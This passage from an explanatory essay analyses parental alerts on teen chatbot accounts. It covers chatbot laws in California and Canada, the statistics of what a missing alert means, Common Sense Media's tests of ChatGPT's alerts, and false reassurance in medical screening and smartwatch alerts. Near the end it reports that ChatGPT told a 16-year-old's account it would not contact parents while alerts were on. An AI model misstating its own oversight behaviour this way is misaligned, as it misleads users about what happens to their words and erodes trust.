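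California has gone further on how chatbots respond to users, but its companion chatbot law, SB 243, does not require operators to alert a parent, a friend or the police. The law took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, which must include referring users who express them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many such referrals they made, but this count will not show how often the person was at risk. California has separate rules on when therapists must protect a potential victim and when they may break confidentiality. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI denies that it has a similar duty.

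Canada has no such law in force yet. Its government has proposed the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, which would also cover large chatbots. As published at first reading, the bill would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This is a low bar, since it requires only a suspicion of a risk and doesn't mention imminence. But the guidelines would not create a duty to report, and the bill wouldn't require companies to search for harmful content. The police guidelines would not cover people who are a danger only to themselves.

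For those users, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. The duty applies when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, so it depends on what the user typed, not on a probability. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a person in crisis can itself do harm. A chatbot could perhaps satisfy both concerns by giving the crisis service's number and staying in the conversation. The government could add measures through regulations, and those measures might one day include alerts to other people.

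Under the bill, the public would learn more about police referrals. Companies would have to tell the Commission their criteria for referrals, how many they made, which police forces they notified and in what circumstances. They would have to publish most of this, but not the circumstances. They wouldn't have to report how many referrals turned out to be right, a figure police would need to judge the next one.

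British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said that it fell short of what the province wanted (Winnipeg Free Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). On 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments to the bill in the new year (howardalaw, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). An amendment requiring companies to report outcomes as well as totals would add little work if the police agreed to send the results back.

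## What silence tells people

Most parents who link their account to a teenager's will never receive an alert. How much that silence can reassure them depends almost entirely on the system's sensitivity.

### The chance of risk without an alert

Suppose for now that the company in the running example turns every flag into an alert, so that silence means the classifier didn't flag the person. The formula resembles the one for positive predictive value, but it covers the people the classifier leaves alone:

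chance of risk without a flag = [base rate × (1 − sensitivity)] / [base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × specificity].

In the example, the classifier leaves 988,665 people unflagged, and 150 of them are at risk, or about 1 in 6,600. Among all users the figure is 1 in 667, so an unflagged person is about a tenth as likely to be at risk as the average user. If the sensitivity were 20%, the classifier would miss 1,200 at-risk people, and an unflagged person's chance of being at risk would fall only to about 1 in 825.

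Silence also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which a parent can use the same way as a flag's. It is about 0.1 for the system with 90% sensitivity and 0.81 for the one with 20%. If the second system sends no flag, a mother who had put the chance that her son is at risk at 5% should lower it only to about 4%, so she has nearly as much reason to talk to him as before.

| Sensitivity | People missed, of 1,500 | Average user without a flag | Child whose parent had put the chance at 5% |
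|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 1 in 6,600 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 750 | 1 in 1,300 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 1 in 825 | 4% |
| No system | 1,500 | 1 in 667 | 5% |

Specificity, which mattered most for the alerts, hardly matters here. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% moves the first figure from 1 in 6,600 to 1 in 6,650. A company that raises its threshold to avoid false alarms makes its alerts more believable, but its silence becomes less believable because it misses more people at risk. Human review has the same effect. In the example, reviewers dismiss alerts about 135 people who are at risk, which raises the chance of risk without an alert to about 1 in 3,500.

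A sensitivity of 20% is possible even with a good classifier. Suppose only a quarter of the teenagers at risk ever mention it to the chatbot, the classifier flags 90% of those, and reviewers pass 90% of the flags. The company then alerts the parents of about 20 in every 100 teenagers at risk. It could still truthfully advertise that more than 99.8% of the teenagers it sends no alert about are not at risk, but a company that never sent any alerts could say the same.

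### Common Sense Media's tests

OpenAI hasn't published the sensitivity of its parental alerts. The best outside evidence is Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment, which includes two kinds of test.

For the first, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before they started typing. They divided the accounts among four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Each conversation ran for a set time, ranging from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or to an hour for two of the characters. Every conversation included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, but no alert arrived in that time or later.

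The second test took weeks. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers typed 990 prompts into a linked account for a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline. Two alerts came, one three hours and the other three days after the first of those 541 prompts. After the launch, the testers typed 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource, into another 13-year-old's account. Two alerts came again, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic.

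OpenAI didn't repeat either of the later alerts, even though the testers kept raising the same subjects. A mother who got one message and then heard nothing for two weeks could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

If alerts depend on an account's history, as Common Sense Media suspects, that is a serious flaw, since a teenager might use ChatGPT for homework for a year before mentioning suicide once. But the accounts that produced alerts differed from the new ones in other ways too. They were paid, and the testers had used them for weeks, which gave OpenAI far more time to finish linking them.

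In reply, OpenAI pointed to the wait of about three hours after linking, which it then added to its help page. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said that much of the alert testing took place before linking had finished and that the results don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The testers checked their records and found that they had tested some accounts before the three-hour mark and others after it, and they stood by their interpretation.

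The testers didn't say how many accounts had been linked for long enough, and that number affects what we can conclude from the lack of alerts. Suppose 13 accounts had all been linked for long enough. If OpenAI alerted parents after 20% of such conversations, there would be only about a 5% chance of 13 conversations in a row producing no alert, so the real rate would probably be lower than 20%. If only four accounts had been linked for long enough, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no alerts even if the system alerted parents half the time. These figures treat the conversations as independent, but the testers based them all on just four characters.

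If OpenAI's explanation is right, the classifier wasn't at fault for the missing alerts, but their absence could still mislead parents. Parents are especially likely to link accounts on an evening when they are worried, and for the first three hours after that, the absence of an alert is no evidence of how their child is doing. At the time of the tests, OpenAI's help page didn't mention the delay.

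The gap was longer for eating disorder alerts. OpenAI announced them on 18 August 2026 but didn't switch them on until 10 September, and according to Common Sense Media it never told parents when it did. Before that date, no conversation about eating, test or real, could have set off an alert, so a parent who had read the announcement had more than three weeks of silence that looked like good news.

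The study has other limits. All the accounts were in the San Francisco area, the teenagers were invented, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* discloses that the institute that ran the tests takes money from industry, including some of the companies whose products it assesses, and that its ratings rest on the judgment of its staff and advisers. This reliance on judgment is a reason for caution about the overall rating of "unacceptable risk", but less so about the alerts, because counting emails takes very little judgment.

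A missing alert also doesn't mean the teenager got no help. After the launch, ChatGPT encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of its replies to prompts that called for a crisis resource, up from 87%. It named a helpline, a professional or a medical resource in 74%, down from 77%. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in helplines displayed to users under 18.

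### Why alerts per prompt is the wrong measure

One news report had the headline *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026). A reader could easily take that rate, 0.4%, for the system's sensitivity.

But sensitivity is measured across people, and all 450 prompts came from one invented girl or boy. One alert is enough to tell a parent about self-harm, so even a perfect system would not have sent 251 of them. If the testers had stopped after 45 prompts and received the same two alerts, the ratio would have been ten times as high, although OpenAI's system would have been the same. Many of the prompts were also about conditions, such as psychosis, that OpenAI doesn't list among its reasons for alerting parents.

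Counting accounts instead of prompts gives the opposite impression, which is equally misleading. Both long-running accounts produced alerts, so the sensitivity for them was two out of two.

The test with new accounts is closer to the right design because each account represents one teenager in one crisis. A better version would use several hundred accounts and vary the length of the history, the time since linking and the type of subscription separately, so that the testers could tell which of these matters. It would count how many crises led to an alert within an hour. It would also need accounts for teenagers who write horror stories or make dark jokes but are not in crisis, because otherwise a system that alerted every parent would get a perfect score.

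Even that would measure only how the system handles people who type about their crisis, and would leave out the teenagers who never mention it.

### False reassurance in medical screening

Doctors have worried about this problem for decades. A woman whose mammogram missed a tumour might ignore a lump because she remembers a clear result. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000), in *False-negative results in screening programmes*, searched 6,660 abstracts for evidence of how such misses affect people. Most of the relevant studies offered only anecdotes. Eight had information on the psychological effects of negative results, and only one looked directly at false negatives. It found that mothers of children with Down's syndrome were more likely to blame others if antenatal screening had missed the condition, and that blaming others was associated with poorer acceptance of the child.

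Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp (2001) report in *False-Negative Results in Screening Programs* that screening tests missed from 1% of cases in some newborn screening to more than 30% in some studies of cervical screening. They found some evidence that missed cases lead to lawsuits, and a strong consensus, though with less evidence, that they damage public confidence. A company that lets parents believe its alerts catch everything should expect lawsuits and a loss of public confidence.

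Later work casts doubt on the size of the problem. Cooper, Harvie and French (2017), in *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, reviewed nine studies that compared people who received a clear result with people who were not screened. Across 55 measures, the differences were mostly small and few were statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues concluded that false reassurance shouldn't count as a significant harm of screening, although they found a high risk of bias in the studies.

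Those studies measured how likely people thought they were to get a disease, how much they worried, how healthy they felt, and whether they smoked, drank, ate well or exercised. Parents could make a different mistake. They might notice that their son has stopped eating and seeing his friends, but assume the app would have alerted them if it were serious. The nearest medical equivalent is a patient who ignores a symptom. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* cites research in which women diagnosed with breast cancer after a clear mammogram said they had delayed seeking help partly because they felt too reassured. But they gave this explanation after their diagnosis, when people look for reasons.

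Many people read a clear test result as a guarantee. *Impact of residual risk messaging to reduce false reassurance following test-negative results* (Batteux, Bonfield and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that 43% of people believe they definitely don't have cervical cancer after a normal smear test. *Introducing a low-risk breast screening pathway into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* cites a cystic fibrosis study in which half of those who had tested negative wrongly thought, three years later, that they had no chance of being a carrier. Neither figure by itself shows that the test caused the belief, since people who have never had a test may also assume they are fine.

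Small changes of wording can affect how many people make this mistake. *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2* reports an experiment in which 1,204 people read about a test for past coronavirus infection. When the test's name included "immunity", 19% thought a positive result meant no future risk of infection, compared with 10% when it included "antibody". "Safety notifications", OpenAI's name for its parental alerts, may have a similar effect, because a parent who gets none could easily think that the child is safe. Calling them "crisis alerts" would imply less about the child's safety.

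Batteux and colleagues tested whether a sentence about the remaining risk helps by showing 1,200 British adults one of eight versions of a message reporting a negative coronavirus test in March 2021. The findings led the health service to rewrite the message it sent to everyone in England who reported a negative rapid test through its tracing service, according to NIHR (2024), the British research funder. But such a sentence doesn't always work. *Neutral, Negative, or Negligible?* found that some people who got a negative result from genetic screening lowered their estimate of their own risk by more than the result justified, and concluded that the letter hadn't explained the result's limits well enough. Lack of education was not the main reason, so companies shouldn't assume that only careless or poorly educated parents will misread silence.

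Screening services send a message even when they find nothing, and can include the caveat in it. A parent whose child never sets off an alert gets no message, so the company has to explain what silence means at some other time.

### How Apple describes its misses

The Apple Watch's high blood pressure feature works the same way. It looks for signs of the condition over 30 days, notifies the wearer if it finds them, and otherwise does nothing. Apple (2025) tested it on people without a diagnosis. Of the 585 participants who turned out to have high blood pressure, the watch notified 241, a sensitivity of 41%. The specificity was 92%. Apple had chosen the threshold to keep false alarms low.

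The likelihood ratio of getting no notification is 0.64, according to Epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases*, so silence is weak evidence of normal blood pressure. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026) describes what that means for different wearers:

| Age | Chance of high blood pressure beforehand | After a notification | After no notification |
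|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A 65-year-old who gets no alert from the watch still has about a one in three chance of having high blood pressure. As with the mother who began at 5%, the lack of an alert is least reassuring for the people with the most reason to worry. These are calculations from Apple's results and national survey data. They don't show that anyone has skipped a check-up because of the watch, although specialists quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* fear that people will.

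When someone sets up the feature, Apple warns that not everyone with high blood pressure will get a notification, and it repeats this on its support page. That warning would be equally true if the watch missed 1 person in 100, but it misses 59. In its paper, Apple describes the 41% that the watch detects as "nearly half". At launch, Apple said it expected to notify over a million people with undiagnosed high blood pressure in the first year. If the sensitivity is the same in daily life as in the study, more than 1.4 million other people with undiagnosed high blood pressure would wear the watch and get no notification.

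Apple still measured how often its blood pressure alerts miss cases and published the number, which OpenAI and Meta have not done for their alerts. Measuring this was easier for Apple because study participants could check their blood pressure with a cuff twice a day. Apple only needs to put the number on the page that customers read.

### A statement of coverage

OpenAI already tells parents a good deal about what its alerts leave out. On its help page, it says that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and that those about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT Work or Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming. Alerts also stop when OpenAI decides that a user has turned 18, and it then notifies both the user and the parent. About missed concerns, OpenAI says only that alerts "may not identify every concern", which has the same fault as Apple's "not all".

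A parent would have to piece all this together from a long page about settings. A company could put the essentials in one short statement and show it when the accounts are linked. This one uses the invented figures from earlier, in which a quarter of teenagers at risk mention it to the chatbot:

> We check what Leo types on this account for signs of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. If our software finds something, a trained reviewer reads it before we contact you. We don't check other apps or any other account he may have. We can't send alerts for the first three hours after you link your accounts, or at all once either of you unlinks them. For every 100 teenagers at risk of suicide, we alert the parents of about 20. About 75 never write about it here, and we miss the other 5. Not hearing from us doesn't mean Leo is well. If something about him worries you, we suggest asking him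 about it, whether or not we have sent you anything.

The line about other accounts is there because a teenager can easily open a second one, and a parent who has linked only the first will hear nothing about it. Common Sense Media's testers typed about 1,000 prompts over a week on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT never moved them into the version for teenagers, even after testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age.

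Better software could help only the 5, so the statement separates them from the 75. To learn about the 75, a company would need an anonymous survey of teenagers, and to learn about the 5, it would need to conduct the clinical interviews described earlier with people its system had not flagged. Until it has done both, it should write "We don't know how often we miss someone". The phrase "may not identify every concern" is more comfortable, but a parent could mistake it for a small error rate.

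Teenagers should see the same statement. On 17 September 2026, ChatGPT told a tester using a 16-year-old's linked account that it would not contact parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who believes that and then learns that her mother was alerted has good reason not to trust the chatbot or the company again.

Parents will forget what they read on the day they linked the accounts, so the company should repeat the statement every few months. This would also help with silence caused by a broken link or a changed email address. The message should describe the system, not the child: "Your accounts are still linked, and alerts are on. This is not a report on how Leo is." A monthly note saying that the company had found nothing of concern would be much worse, because it would give parents an all-clear from a test that misses most cases.

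Schools and parents also shouldn't drop a precaution just because no alert has come. *Sense and sensitivity*, on the ethics of inaccurate coronavirus tests, argues against using negative results from an insensitive test to excuse people from restrictions. By the same reasoning, a school counsellor who sees a student every week should not cancel the meetings after a term without alerts.

Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp warn that people who hear more about the limits of screening may be less willing to take part. Similarly, some parents who read that the company alerts only 20 families in 100 may not link their accounts, and their children will lose whatever protection the alerts offer. The company could estimate how many by showing the statement to a random half of parents new to the service and the current wording to the rest. After three months, it could compare how many in each group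 had linked accounts, and ask those who had received no alerts what they thought that meant.
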